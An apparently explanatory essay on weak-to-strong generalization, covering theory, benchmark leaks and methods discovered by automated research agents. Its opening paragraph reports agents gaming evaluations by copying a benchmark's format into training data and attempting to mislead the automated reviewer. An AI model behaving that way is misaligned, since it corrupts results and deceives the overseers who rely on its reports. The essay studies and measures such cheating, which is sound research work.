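People or AI monitors can also look for leaks by reading the agents' code and logs. Besides the lucky reruns, Chen and colleagues' monitor found ten cases of training data that copied a benchmark's format and eight attempts to mislead the automated reviewer that approves each method (some cases fit more than one group). None of these attempts reached the top three. But the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor detected, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

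In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that tests whether research agents can locate hacks, and found that current agents aren't good enough at it. The same study describes an apparently unintended leak in a benchmark built by an agent. Its supposedly neutral evidence files contained notes that gave away the answers, and models tested on it got near-perfect scores. An AI reviewer found the notes when it read the files. The scores alone would only have suggested that the benchmark was too easy.

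### One dataset and one pair of models

Even if a high score isn't due to luck or leaks, the method may work only in the setting where the agents developed it. The April search used one chat dataset, one teacher and one student. A test set with thousands of questions is hard to fit by accident, but a method could do well on new questions from that dataset and still depend on something peculiar to those two models.

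*cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computers, gives a clear example of this kind of fitting. The researchers wanted to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. They gave a coding agent the results of six models, and it tried 34 ways of choosing the tasks and making the estimate. The average error on those six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. One extra model is a small test, but the method got no better on it. Chen and colleagues also found that gains didn't carry over when they let agents optimize a single benchmark.

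The April evidence is mixed. Wen and colleagues tested the best method on the two datasets they had held out, and it reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. They adjusted its settings for each dataset but did not change the method itself. Neither luck nor overuse of the chat test set can easily explain the 0.94 on math. The lower score on code suggests that the method relies partly on something that the chat and math datasets share and the coding dataset has less of.

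The team also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's training system and a different set of chat preferences. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Because the models, the data and the training system all changed together, this result can't show which of them mattered. Repeating the chat experiment with a few other pairs of small open models would isolate the effect of the models and take little compute.

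## What would explain when weak supervision works

Running the April method on more models and datasets would show only whether it works on those. Predicting whether it will work on others requires a claim about what it depends on, such as a mechanistic hypothesis that a particular property of the data, the teacher or the student makes it work. Such a hypothesis also implies conditions under which the method should fail, and those conditions have to be specific enough to write down before the experiment.

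People often offer procedures, motivating stories or correlations as explanations. For the confidence loss from 2023, "It mixes the teacher's label with the student's own guess" describes the procedure. "It lets the student trust its own judgement" is a motivating story, and it fits a failure just as well, since a student can be confident and wrong. "Students that disagree more with their teachers score higher" would be a correlation from finished runs, which doesn't show whether the disagreement causes the gain. A mechanistic hypothesis might be that the loss works because the student is usually right when it is confident and the teacher disagrees. If so, the loss should do harm on any dataset where those confident disagreements are mostly mistakes, and an experimenter with gold labels can look for such a dataset.

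A little arithmetic shows what a hypothesis about weak supervision has to explain. When a question has two possible answers and student and teacher disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share D of the questions, and the student is right on a share p of those, then

student accuracy − teacher accuracy = D × (2p − 1)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 75% right, and they disagree on 35% of the questions. The student must then be right in 25 of every 35 disagreements, so p, the share of disagreements where the student is right, is 0.71. If p were below a half, the student would do worse than its teacher, and more disagreement would widen the gap. Training on the teacher's labels pushes D, the rate of disagreement, towards 0 and gives no direct reason for p to be high. Theorists have proposed several reasons why it might be.

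### Misfit between student and teacher

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) studied tasks where the model predicts a number, such as a molecule's solubility. Error is the average squared difference from the truth. The student keeps its pretrained features fixed and picks the function of those features that comes closest to the teacher's labels. The theorem assumes that the set of functions the student can pick from contains the true function and is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The set is convex if training changes only the network's last, linear layer.

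Write t for the truth, w for the teacher, s for the trained student, and d(a, b) for the average of (a − b)² over the data. Because the set is convex and contains both s and t, it also contains every function on the line between them, s + λ(t − s) for λ from 0 to 1. The student is already the closest function to the teacher, so none of these can be closer:

d(s + λ(t − s), w) ≥ d(s, w)

Expanding the left side gives d(s, w) + 2λ E[(t − s)(s − w)] + λ² d(s, t), where E is the average over the data. Subtract d(s, w) from both sides, divide by λ and let λ shrink to 0. What remains is

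E[(t − s)(s − w)] ≥ 0

Since t − w = (t − s) + (s − w), the teacher's error expands in the same way:

d(w, t) = d(s, t) + d(s, w) + 2 E[(t − s)(s − w)]

The last term is zero or positive, so leaving it out gives the result:

d(s, t) ≤ d(w, t) − d(s, w)

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between student and teacher, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

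The link between disagreement and gain holds only for a student that matched the teacher as closely as it could, so it isn't a reason to make students disagree more. A student that answers at random disagrees a great deal and gains nothing. The mechanistic hypothesis is that the gain comes from the student's features being able to express the truth but not the teacher's mistakes, and disagreement is better seen as a symptom of this. The hypothesis also predicts what happens when the teacher's errors are systematic and easy to copy. If the student's features can reproduce the teacher's labels exactly, the closest match is a copy of the teacher, so the misfit and the gain are both 0.

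In experiments on synthetic data, three molecular datasets, essay scores and French reviews of public services, the gain closely followed the misfit. But these students trained only a linear layer. Because all linear functions were available, the student could have moved in either direction along the line through s and t, which forces the middle term to be exactly 0 and turns the inequality into an equation. A close match therefore shows that the assumptions roughly held, but is weak evidence about causes.

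They did not always hold. In all 24 combinations of teacher and dataset that the study lists for the molecular data, the student's average error was higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit. In one case, the teacher's error minus the misfit was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the student's actual error was 1.39. A second theorem allows for this by adding error terms for a truth slightly outside the set and for limited data. The data terms shrink with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving them takes 16 times as much data.

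The same study shows that an experimenter can't tell from misfit alone whether the student gained or lost accuracy. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that a good model taught a poor one, the misfit matched the student's loss in accuracy instead of its gain. The same thing happened without a swap when they gave both models very little pretraining data, because the larger model then learned worse features than the smaller one.

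Language-model experiments usually involve classification, where squared error is not the natural measure. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of k models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a whole language model for a short time, which neither version covers.

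Burns and colleagues also found that, on their language tasks, larger students agreed less often with the teacher where the teacher was wrong. A simple reading of the theory suggests the opposite, because a larger network can express more functions, including the teacher's mistakes. Presumably, copying depends on how easily a model learns the mistakes in a short training run, rather than on whether it could express them. But ease of learning is harder to measure, and this explanation no longer follows from the theorem.

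### Correctly labelled neighbours

A student can also fix its teacher's mistakes because similar examples often have correct labels. Suppose a rule marks the film review "It's incredible how dull this is" as positive because it contains the word "incredible". A paraphrase that uses "horrible" instead gets the correct label. A student that gives both sentences the same label can't fit both labels, and if most such paraphrases are labelled correctly, it fits the data best by getting both right.

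Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a theorem. They define which examples count as neighbours, such as paraphrases of each other. The data has expansion c if, whenever a sufficiently large group makes up a share u of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours make up more than a share c × u of the mislabelled examples. The theorem needs this only for groups the student could produce. The student must also be robust, meaning it usually gives neighbours the same answer.

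For example, if a teacher mislabels 20% of the reviews in one class and c is 0.8, a fully robust student might be right on 95% of the correctly labelled reviews. Its right answers carry over to neighbouring reviews, which include more than 76% (0.8 × 95%) of the mislabelled ones. Its error on the whole class is therefore below 8.8% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 24%). If c is only 0.1, the same calculation gives a bound of 22.1%, which is above the teacher's 20% error, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the student improves on the teacher.

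Expansion is low when mistakes cluster. If a teacher mislabels every sarcastic review, and paraphrases of sarcastic reviews are also sarcastic, then mislabelled examples mostly have mislabelled neighbours. A student can copy the mistake and still label neighbouring examples consistently. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the student to correct systematic errors like this one.

Lang and colleagues tested the idea on IMDb film reviews. Their teacher was a rule that compares how often "incredible" and "horrible" appear and gives no label if they tie. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into a list of numbers. The table gives the student's worst result from five training runs on the reviews that the rule had labelled.

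| Reviews | Teacher's error | Measured expansion | Limit on student's error from the theory | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected the teacher where the theory predicted it would, and did slightly worse than the teacher where the theory made no such prediction. The second row is weaker evidence than the first, because a limit of 37% means only that the theory doesn't guarantee success. The student could have beaten the teacher without contradicting it. Most of these theories share this weakness, since they give sufficient conditions for a gain, and predicting failure requires necessary ones.

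Expansion is also hard to measure. Finding the group of examples with the lowest expansion is computationally infeasible, so the researchers trained several students and took the lowest value they found. The true minimum may be lower, which would make the calculated limits too optimistic. The researchers also needed true labels to separate the correctly labelled examples from the wrongly labelled ones.

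The theory does explain why the choice of student matters. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that only counts words could put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It would fit the teacher's labels perfectly and learn nothing more. The theorem doesn't apply to this student because it isn't robust: swapping one word in a review would flip its answer. The teacher and the data are the same as in the experiment that worked.

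### Examples with two kinds of pattern

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) build on the expansion theorem to ask which training examples produce the gain. They assume that each example may contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, and a hard one, which only the student can use. In math solutions, for instance, an absurd final answer might be an easy sign of a mistake, and a faulty algebra step might be a hard one.

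The teacher labels examples with an easy pattern fairly reliably, but those with only an easy pattern can't teach the student anything new. Examples with only a hard pattern could, but the teacher labels them too poorly. The student therefore has to learn the hard pattern from overlapping examples, which contain both. When a solution has both an absurd final answer and a faulty step, the teacher gets the label right because of the answer, and the student can use that label to learn what a faulty step looks like. It can then spot faulty steps in solutions whose final answers look reasonable.

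Overlap density is the share of overlapping examples. (One of the methods the April agents found has the same name.) Under these assumptions, a dataset of 5,000 examples with an overlap density of 10% has only 500 examples from which the student can learn the hard pattern.

Overlap can't be observed directly, so Shin and colleagues estimate it without gold labels. They treat examples on which the teacher has low confidence as containing only hard patterns. Among the rest, they count an example as overlapping if its internal representation is similar enough to that of a low-confidence example.

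They tested this on 19 language datasets with Qwen1.5-0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student, training only linear classifiers on the models' features. For each dataset, they kept the training set size fixed and raised the share of overlapping examples from 0 to 100%. Student accuracy generally rose with the share, and in the best cases it approached the ceiling. Experiments with rules as teachers showed a similar trend.

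Differences in label accuracy and the choice of comparison group weaken this result. The teacher is confident on overlapping examples by construction, while the comparison group includes low-confidence examples. Raising the share of overlapping examples therefore probably makes the labels more accurate, which alone could help the student. Examples with only easy patterns are a better comparison because their labels are also good. Shin and colleagues made that comparison on synthetic data, where adding such examples did not help the student on hard ones, but their main language experiments mixed the two other groups together.

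The other weakness is that the theory is hard to disprove. The study describes three regimes, in which the student does worse than the teacher, about as well, or close to the ceiling, depending on how much overlap there is and how noisy the estimate is. If a dataset shows no benefit, one can attribute that to noise in the estimate. A real test would require assigning each dataset to a regime before training the student.

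In the published estimates, the procedure classed 77% of the training examples from Amazon product reviews as overlapping, 40% of those from Anthropic's chat preference data, and 13% of those from PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases. The gap between the first two is consistent with the puzzling 2023 result that weak supervision worked on standard language tasks but poorly on chat preferences. But if overlap explains this result, weak supervision should work even worse on PAWS, which is also a standard language task.

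This theory doesn't account for systematic errors, because it assumes that the teacher is mostly right on examples with easy patterns. Suppose the teacher's easy pattern for judging chatbot replies is that longer ones are better. The teacher will then confidently mislabel many short, accurate replies. The estimation procedure would count some of these as overlapping, and training on them would teach the student to prefer length.

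### Random errors and different features

The accounts so far assume that the teacher lacks some ability that the student has, but students also beat their teachers on tasks that the teacher can do well. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Discrepancies are Virtue*. Part of a teacher's error, called variance, comes from noise in its own training labels and would change if it had trained on a different sample. The rest, called bias, would stay the same. Dong and colleagues show that a student can filter out much of the variance.

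Their example is recognizing the make of a car in a photo. The teacher uses the car's shape, which takes many features to describe, and the student uses the logo, which takes few. Noise in the teacher's training labels distorts what it has learned about shapes. The resulting mistakes are unrelated to the logo, so they are effectively random for a student that uses only logos, and they average out with enough examples.

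The number of independent directions among the features that a model uses for a task is its intrinsic dimension. Let d_w be this number for the teacher, d_s for the student, and k a measure of how much the two sets of features overlap, from 0 up to the smaller of the two. N is the number of examples that the teacher labels. For linear models on features with a normal distribution, the formula is

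student variance / teacher variance = [k + (d_s / N)(d_w − k)] / d_w

The student keeps the part of the teacher's variance that lies in the k features they share, however much data it gets. The rest shrinks as the amount of data, N, grows. With d_w = 200, d_s = 100 and N = 10,000, the student keeps about 6% of the teacher's variance if k is 10, and about 46% if k is 90.

This is a good mechanistic hypothesis in that it lets us predict where the gain should disappear. When the teacher's training labels contain little noise, there is little variance to remove. In synthetic experiments, Dong and colleagues found that the student could fail to beat the teacher once they reduced the noise. The theory also implies that a teacher too similar to its student is a bad choice. Goel and colleagues, whose study Dong and colleagues cite, saw the same pattern across many pairs of models.

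Dong and colleagues also tested the theory on language, using four small BERT models to teach a larger model, Electra, to judge the sentiment of film reviews. This time they fine-tuned the whole models. As the theory predicts, PGR was higher when the teacher shared a smaller fraction of its features with the student. But that fraction fell steadily from the smallest teacher (1.2%) to the largest (0.2%), so the result could equally be an effect of teacher size. In the image experiments, too, the larger teachers mostly shared less with the student. The fractions are also so small that the formula predicts every student will inherit almost none of the variance, so at best it can explain how the teachers rank.

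A second test is more convincing because it changes the supposed cause directly. The researchers kept the same teacher and student but randomly flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels, and PGR rose as more labels were flipped. This would be odd if weak supervision worked only by passing on abilities that the teacher lacks.

More labelled data for the teacher improves both models, but in these experiments it tended to lower PGR because the teacher improved faster than its student. With enough labelled data, training the student on it directly beat weak supervision. PGR can therefore be high even when weak supervision is a poor choice of training method.

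The theory explains little about systematic errors, which count as bias. Dong and colleagues prove only that the student's bias is no larger than the teacher's plus a small term for the student's own limits. They suggest that a different mechanism may be at work when bias dominates, and that a student with more dimensions might then do better, whereas under the variance account one with fewer does better. Human supervisors who share a misconception would make systematic errors, and collecting more of their labels would not average them out.

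### Knowledge the student already has

Burns and colleagues proposed in 2023 that weak supervision works by elicitation, meaning that the teacher's labels only point the student to what it already knows. The idea remains current and appears in the title of a 2026 paper, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization: Feature Elicitation from Latent Knowledge*.

Some of the 2023 results support it. On many of seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five worked examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels, so they evidently needed little teaching. Fine-tuning on weak labels, some of which were wrong, also made the right answers easier to find in a model's internal activations. A linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts an answer from those activations, averaged 72% accuracy when trained with gold labels on the original student. A probe on a student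 first fine-tuned on weak labels reached 78%, and full fine-tuning on gold labels gave 82%.

The students' pretraining data may have included similar questions, which would make elicitation look easier than it will be for knowledge that nobody has written down. Burns and colleagues raise this concern. Their image experiment partly addresses it, since the vision students were pretrained without class labels and still recovered about half of the gap.

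A bigger difficulty is that "the student already knows" can become circular. If the only evidence that the student knew the task is that weak supervision worked, no result could count against the explanation. It needs a separate measure of what the student knew beforehand, such as the number of correctly labeled examples the student needs to reach its ceiling. If a handful is enough, the student probably knew the task already. A student that needs thousands is learning the task from the labels, and will presumably learn the weak teacher's mistakes too. Elicitation therefore predicts a high PGR on tasks that take a handful of examples and a low PGR on tasks that take thousands.

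When the teacher's errors are easy to copy, the outcome depends on which task the labels seem to indicate. The labels fit "give the right answer" fairly well, but they fit "give the answer this teacher would give" perfectly. If the second task is also easy for the student to pick up, the elicitation explanation predicts that the student will learn to imitate the teacher. The experiment described earlier, which added the teacher's opinion to each question, fits this prediction.

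Burns and colleagues ran a subtler version with linear classifiers on SciQ, a set of science questions. They compared two kinds of teacher with equal accuracy. One used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The other gave the correct answers, with some flipped at random. Students did little better than the first kind of teacher but substantially better than the second. In another experiment, the team made several sets of labels with the same error rate but with the errors in different places, such as on the longest questions. The results varied widely between sets, and students learned the errors on long questions especially fast.

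These experiments show that a teacher's accuracy is not enough to predict how well its student will do. They are less useful for choosing between theories, because every theory here predicts that random errors will do less harm than errors a student can easily copy. Success with randomly flipped labels doesn't even require elicitation, since a student with no prior knowledge can learn a task from enough of them.

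The theories differ more on what extra data should do. If elicitation is the main cause, a modest number of weak labels should bring nearly all the gain. If overlap is the main cause, extra examples should help only if they contain both kinds of pattern. If the variance account is right, any extra examples from the same source should help, up to the limit set by the shared features.

### What is visible without gold labels

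A real overseer would want to know whether these conditions hold before trusting a student. Each theory involves some quantities the overseer can measure without gold labels and others that require gold labels or an assumption.

| Theory | Measurable without gold labels | Requires gold labels or an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit | How much student and teacher disagree | The teacher's error, and whether the student's features fit the truth |
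| Expansion | How often the student changes its answer between neighbours | Which labels are wrong, and so the value of c |
| Overlap density | The teacher's confidence, and which examples resemble each other | Whether the teacher's confident labels are right |
| Different features | How far the two models' features overlap | How much of the teacher's error is random |
| Elicitation | The untrained student's answers, and whether they are consistent | Whether those answers are right |

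A more ingenious measurement can't remove the need for the last column. If a student and its teacher disagree on 250 of 1,000 two-choice questions, and the student is right on 200 of those, it beats the teacher by 15 percentage points. If the correct answers to those 250 questions were reversed, the student would be 15 points worse, but the teacher's labels, the student's answers, and both models' confidence and features would be exactly the same. So p in the formula at the start can't be measured without gold labels, although D can.

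When somebody can check a few answers, this is a small problem, because only the disagreements need checking. If the student is right on 40 of 50 randomly chosen disagreements, the estimate of p is 0.8 with a standard error of about 0.06, which is clearly above a half. When nobody can check any answers, the overseer has to assume something about p, such as that the student's features fit the truth better than they fit the teacher's mistakes. A mechanistic hypothesis makes that assumption explicit, so researchers can at least test it on tasks where the answers are known.

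## What the discovered methods reveal

The April agents had to raise PGR but didn't have to state a hypothesis. Wen and colleagues published descriptions and pseudocode for five of the methods the agents found on the chat preference dataset. The descriptions explain what each method does and sometimes give an intuition, but they don't predict where it should fail. Each method relies on a stand-in for the gold labels, such as agreement between two models, so it should fail wherever that stand-in stops correlating with the right answers.

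The five methods have PGRs of 0.93, 0.78, 0.75, 0.68 and 0.62, so the method that scored 0.97 isn't one of them. Wen and colleagues and Anthropic, in its summary, both give that method's scores, but neither names it or explains how it works. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, an overview of the released code, lists only baseline methods. The top-scoring method may not be much more complicated than the others, because complexity rose with PGR early in the search, then stayed about level while PGR kept climbing. Wen and colleagues tracked complexity by counting lines of code and pseudocode and by having Claude rate the code.

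### EM Posterior

EM Posterior, which scored 0.78, is the easiest method to follow on a single item. Each item in the chat dataset is a pair of replies, and the question is whether the first is better. The teacher has labeled each pair "yes" or "no", and some of these labels are wrong. The method uses the student's answers to decide which labels to change.

The method starts by asking the untrained student the question in three wordings, each with the answers in both orders. This gives six margins, each the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. A margin far from 0 means the student strongly favours one answer. Together, the margins supply a prior, the probability of "yes" before taking the teacher's label into account.

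The method also estimates the teacher's error rates. Suppose the teacher says "yes" on 70% of the items where "yes" is right (a true-positive rate of 0.7) and on 30% of the items where "yes" is wrong (a false-positive rate of 0.3). On one particular item, it says "no". This teacher says "no" 30% of the time when the right answer is "yes" and 70% of the time when it is "no", so Bayes' rule gives

posterior for "yes" = (prior × 0.3) / (prior × 0.3 + (1 − prior) × 0.7)

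If the student's prior for "yes" is 0.8, the posterior is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, and the label flips to "yes". If the prior is 0.55, the posterior is 0.165 / 0.48, or about 0.34, and the label stays "no". The label changes at a prior of 0.7, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.85.

The student then trains on the posteriors instead of the teacher's labels. Its predictions should now be better than its untrained guesses, so the method uses them to re-estimate the teacher's error rates and recompute the posteriors. It does this twice. Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation-maximization, hence the "EM".

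EleutherAI had already described weak supervision in similar terms. A weak teacher's labels are stronger evidence for its rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. EM Posterior applies this reasoning to one answer at a time.

### Failures on code and on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied two of the discovered methods to the math and code datasets. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, where its score was still about double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on math but hurt performance on code. They attribute this harm to its heavy use of the student's zero-shot predictions, the answers the student gives without training on the task, which were much weaker on code than on math.

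That sounds like EM Posterior, but it could be a different method. In its summary, Anthropic calls the two methods the agents' highest-scoring ones, which would rule out EM Posterior because at least two methods scored higher. Wen and colleagues describe the two only as "representative", so one of them could be EM Posterior.

The accounts also disagree about which method was tried on Claude Sonnet 4, where the gain was 0.5 points and within the noise. Wen and colleagues say it was EM Posterior, while Anthropic's summary says it was the agents' most effective method. They can't both be right, since EM Posterior scored 0.78 and the best method scored 0.97. The Decoder's news report, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, combines the two accounts and gives the 0.5 points as the result of the best method. Wen and colleagues' account is probably correct, because it describes the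 method and points to its pseudocode. If so, neither account reports a trial of the 0.97 method on a large model.

The worked example shows why EM Posterior would do so little on Sonnet 4. According to Wen and colleagues, the model's margins on the production data were too weak to correct the labels much. With the example's error rates, no margin between −0.85 and 0.85 can flip a label. If nearly all the margins are that small, the student trains on labels close to the teacher's originals, and the gain should be close to 0.

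Harm on code instead requires margins that are large enough to change labels but often wrong. If the second method works like EM Posterior, the way it estimates error rates would make this worse. Without gold labels, it has to assume the student's priors are accurate and choose the rates that best fit the teacher's labels. Suppose the student gives half the items a prior of 0.9 and the other half a prior of 0.1. If the teacher says "yes" on 66% of the first half and 34% of the second, the rates that fit are 0.7 and 0.3, as in the example.

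But suppose the student's priors are just as confident but no more accurate than guesses. The same teacher's labels will then be "yes" on about 50% of each half, because the halves are unrelated to the right answers. Both fitted rates are now 0.5, so the method treats the teacher's labels as uninformative, and every posterior equals the student's prior. The method has replaced labels that were 70% right with guesses. The real method wouldn't fail this cleanly, because it lets the error rates vary from item to item and re-estimates them after training, but it has the same weakness.

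Wen and colleagues suspect that the result on Sonnet 4 was "an elicitation failure on our part rather than a fundamental limitation". They had only asked the model to choose A or B in a single token, and they suggest letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigns to the replies themselves. This is plausible, since a model as capable as Sonnet 4 can presumably distinguish good replies from bad ones better than its one-token answers show. But nobody has reported the follow-up experiment, and larger margins would help only if they favored the right answers.

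### A probe trained on consistency

The method that scored 0.93 builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS), a technique that Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, developed to find out what a model knows even when its output is false. They took a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?", attached each of the two answers in turn, and recorded the model's internal activations for both versions. They then trained a linear probe to turn activations into a probability that the statement is true. If the probe gives p₁ for the "yes" version and p₂ for the "no" version, the training loss is

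(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

Neither term uses labels. The first is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when either probability is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every statement.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on gold labels. When the researchers put misleading examples, questions with wrong answers, at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

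The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used gold labels to pick the more accurate direction, though they also outline a way to do without them. The April method picks the direction that agrees more often with the weak teacher's labels. Even a poor teacher is good enough. If the probe is right on 80% of items, the teacher is right on 60%, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 56%. With 1,000 items, that is almost four standard errors above 50%.

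The agents' full method goes through these steps:

1. It shows the student each pair of replies in both orders, trains a probe on every layer and keeps the probe with the lowest loss.
2. It resamples the training data. Items on which the probe and the teacher agree get a weight equal to the higher of their two confidences. The others get a small fraction of the lower one, so they rarely appear.
3. It trains the student on this data for one pass, using the teacher's labels.
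4. It refines the student with an evolution strategy, which needs no labels. This makes a small random change to the student's adjustable parameters, tries the opposite change as well, and moves towards whichever does better on 200 unlabelled training examples.
5. It repeats everything with 16 random seeds and averages the predictions, leaving out the most extreme.

In the fourth step, "better" means more consistent and more confident. If p is the probability that the first reply beats the second, and q is the probability that the second beats the first when they trade places, each example scores

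(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

A student that gives 0.9 to whichever reply comes first (p = 0.9, q = 0.9) scores 0.16, while one that gives 0.9 to the same reply in both orders (p = 0.9, q = 0.1) scores 0.80. The refinement therefore discourages the student from judging by position, a known weakness of language models used as judges. Much of the gain may come from this effect, which is specific to pairs of replies. The math and code datasets have one solution per item, so the method would have to swap something else there, such as the words "correct" and "incorrect".

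### Consistent answers that aren't true

A student that always gives 0.9 to the longer reply also scores 0.80. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the original CCS loss has the same problem. If a probe gives p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 for questions with some feature, and the reverse for questions without it, both terms of the loss are exactly 0, whatever the feature is. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the probe has found truth rather than another feature that divides the questions in two.

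The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy at predicting the reviews' sentiment fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes identified the added word every time. In a more realistic version, each prompt said what a character called Alice thought of the review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

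They also found that CCS made much the same predictions as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activations vary most. This suggests that the consistency loss contributes little, and that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent. When truth is the most prominent feature, as it apparently was on many of the 2022 datasets, the probe looks like a truth detector.

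One proposed repair, *Cluster-norm*, assumes that a distracting feature will split the activations into groups. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalizes each group separately so that the difference between groups no longer dominates. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried this in preliminary tests and found that it didn't change their conclusions. They tested a wider range of methods that don't use labels for the target task, on data with more natural distractions. When one of two math solutions came with a note that a character agreed with it, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because those features are less prominent to the model.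 On political statements, most methods gave answers that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts, even when the prompt asked about the facts.

Unbalanced data also caused problems. In a test on computer commands, 99% of the training examples were safe and 1% were malicious. None of the methods trained on this data had more than a 75% chance of ranking a random safe example above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 50%. Combining many probes, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only sometimes. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these can go unnoticed in real use, where there are no gold labels to reveal them.

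They didn't test weak-to-strong methods, and the April method, unlike a bare probe, also has the teacher's labels. Whether these labels solve the problem depends on what the probe has found. Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of items, and the method keeps only the items where the teacher and the probe agree.

| What the probe follows | Items kept | Teacher's labels that are right among them |
|---|---|---|
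| The right answer on 80% of items, with errors unrelated to the teacher's | 56% | 86% |
| A feature unrelated to both the answer and the teacher's labels | 50% | 60% |
| Reply length, which also causes all of the teacher's errors | 80% | 50% |

The last row assumes that 40 of the 60 correct labels in every 100 favour the longer reply and 20 favour the shorter. The method keeps all 40 mistakes and discards the 20 labels that show the longer reply isn't always better. So the teacher protects against an irrelevant feature like "Banana", which only wastes half the data, but not against a feature that also misleads the teacher.

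None of this casts doubt on the 0.93 itself. Wen and colleagues measured it with gold labels on held-out questions, some from other chat benchmarks, so the student did get most of the answers right. But that doesn't show the probe was responsible, because the method also removes position bias and averages 16 students. On a dataset where length, flattery or political leaning is more prominent than quality, the same procedure could fail without any change in the quantities it monitors.

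### Overlap Density, and whether it is alien

Overlap Density, which scored 0.75, keeps the teacher's labels unchanged and picks the half of the training examples that looks most useful. It ranks examples by a weighted sum of four measures. The first is whether a simple classifier, trained on the student's internal representations of other examples, can predict the teacher's label. The second is whether the most similar examples have the same label, and the third is how many similar examples there are. The fourth is how close the teacher's confidence in the label is to about 89%. According to notes in the pseudocode, too much confidence suggests a shortcut and too little suggests noise.

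The name matches the theory by Shin and colleagues, in which the student learns hard patterns from examples that also contain an easy pattern. Claude may have seen the term in its training data. Both procedures use the teacher's confidence and the similarity between examples, but only Shin and colleagues' procedure looks for examples the teacher is confident about that resemble the ones it is unsure about. The agents' formula favours labels that agree with those of similar examples, which is closer to the theory of correctly labelled neighbours, and closer still to ordinary methods for cleaning noisy labels.

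People had already considered most of Overlap Density, although Wen and colleagues give it as their example of an "alien" idea when discussing ideas that people would not have considered. EleutherAI trained the same two kinds of probe, a logistic classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier, on a strong student's activations and the weak teacher's labels. It then dropped the 10% of examples on which the probe and the teacher disagreed most. EleutherAI found that this filtering did worse than plain training on the teacher's labels. The new result was that the agents' version did much better than any human-tuned baseline.

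It's hard to say why the agents' results differed from EleutherAI's. The agents discarded 50% of the data rather than 10%, added two more measures, used a different student, and could use the PGR to adjust the weights. EleutherAI also looked for improvements across 21 datasets, and its probes occasionally beat plain training on individual datasets. An idea that fails on average can still do well on the one dataset where an agent is searching.

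Anthropic uses "alien science" for future ideas that people may struggle to verify, and says its researchers can still interpret what the agents did. Overlap Density is easy enough to interpret that one can predict where it should fail. Like the procedure of Shin and colleagues, it has no defence against a teacher's systematic errors. The resulting wrong labels are predictable and agree with their neighbours, so it would rank them highly.

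### Two names borrowed from information theory

MDL Curriculum (0.68) is named after minimum description length, the principle that the best account of some data is the one that compresses it most. The method treats the teacher's confidence in a label as a sign that the label is compressible, without measuring compression. It trains the student for two epochs (passes through the data) on the more confidently labeled half, then for three epochs on all the data at half the learning rate.

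MDL Curriculum's score is surprising because the method appears to be one of the four human-tuned baselines, the one that trained only on the teacher's confident labels, with a second phase added. The best of the four recovered 0.23 of the gap, and MDL Curriculum recovered about three times as much. Perhaps the second phase matters a great deal, or perhaps the two researchers didn't find good settings for the first. Either way, the teacher's labels contained more usable information than the human baselines suggested.

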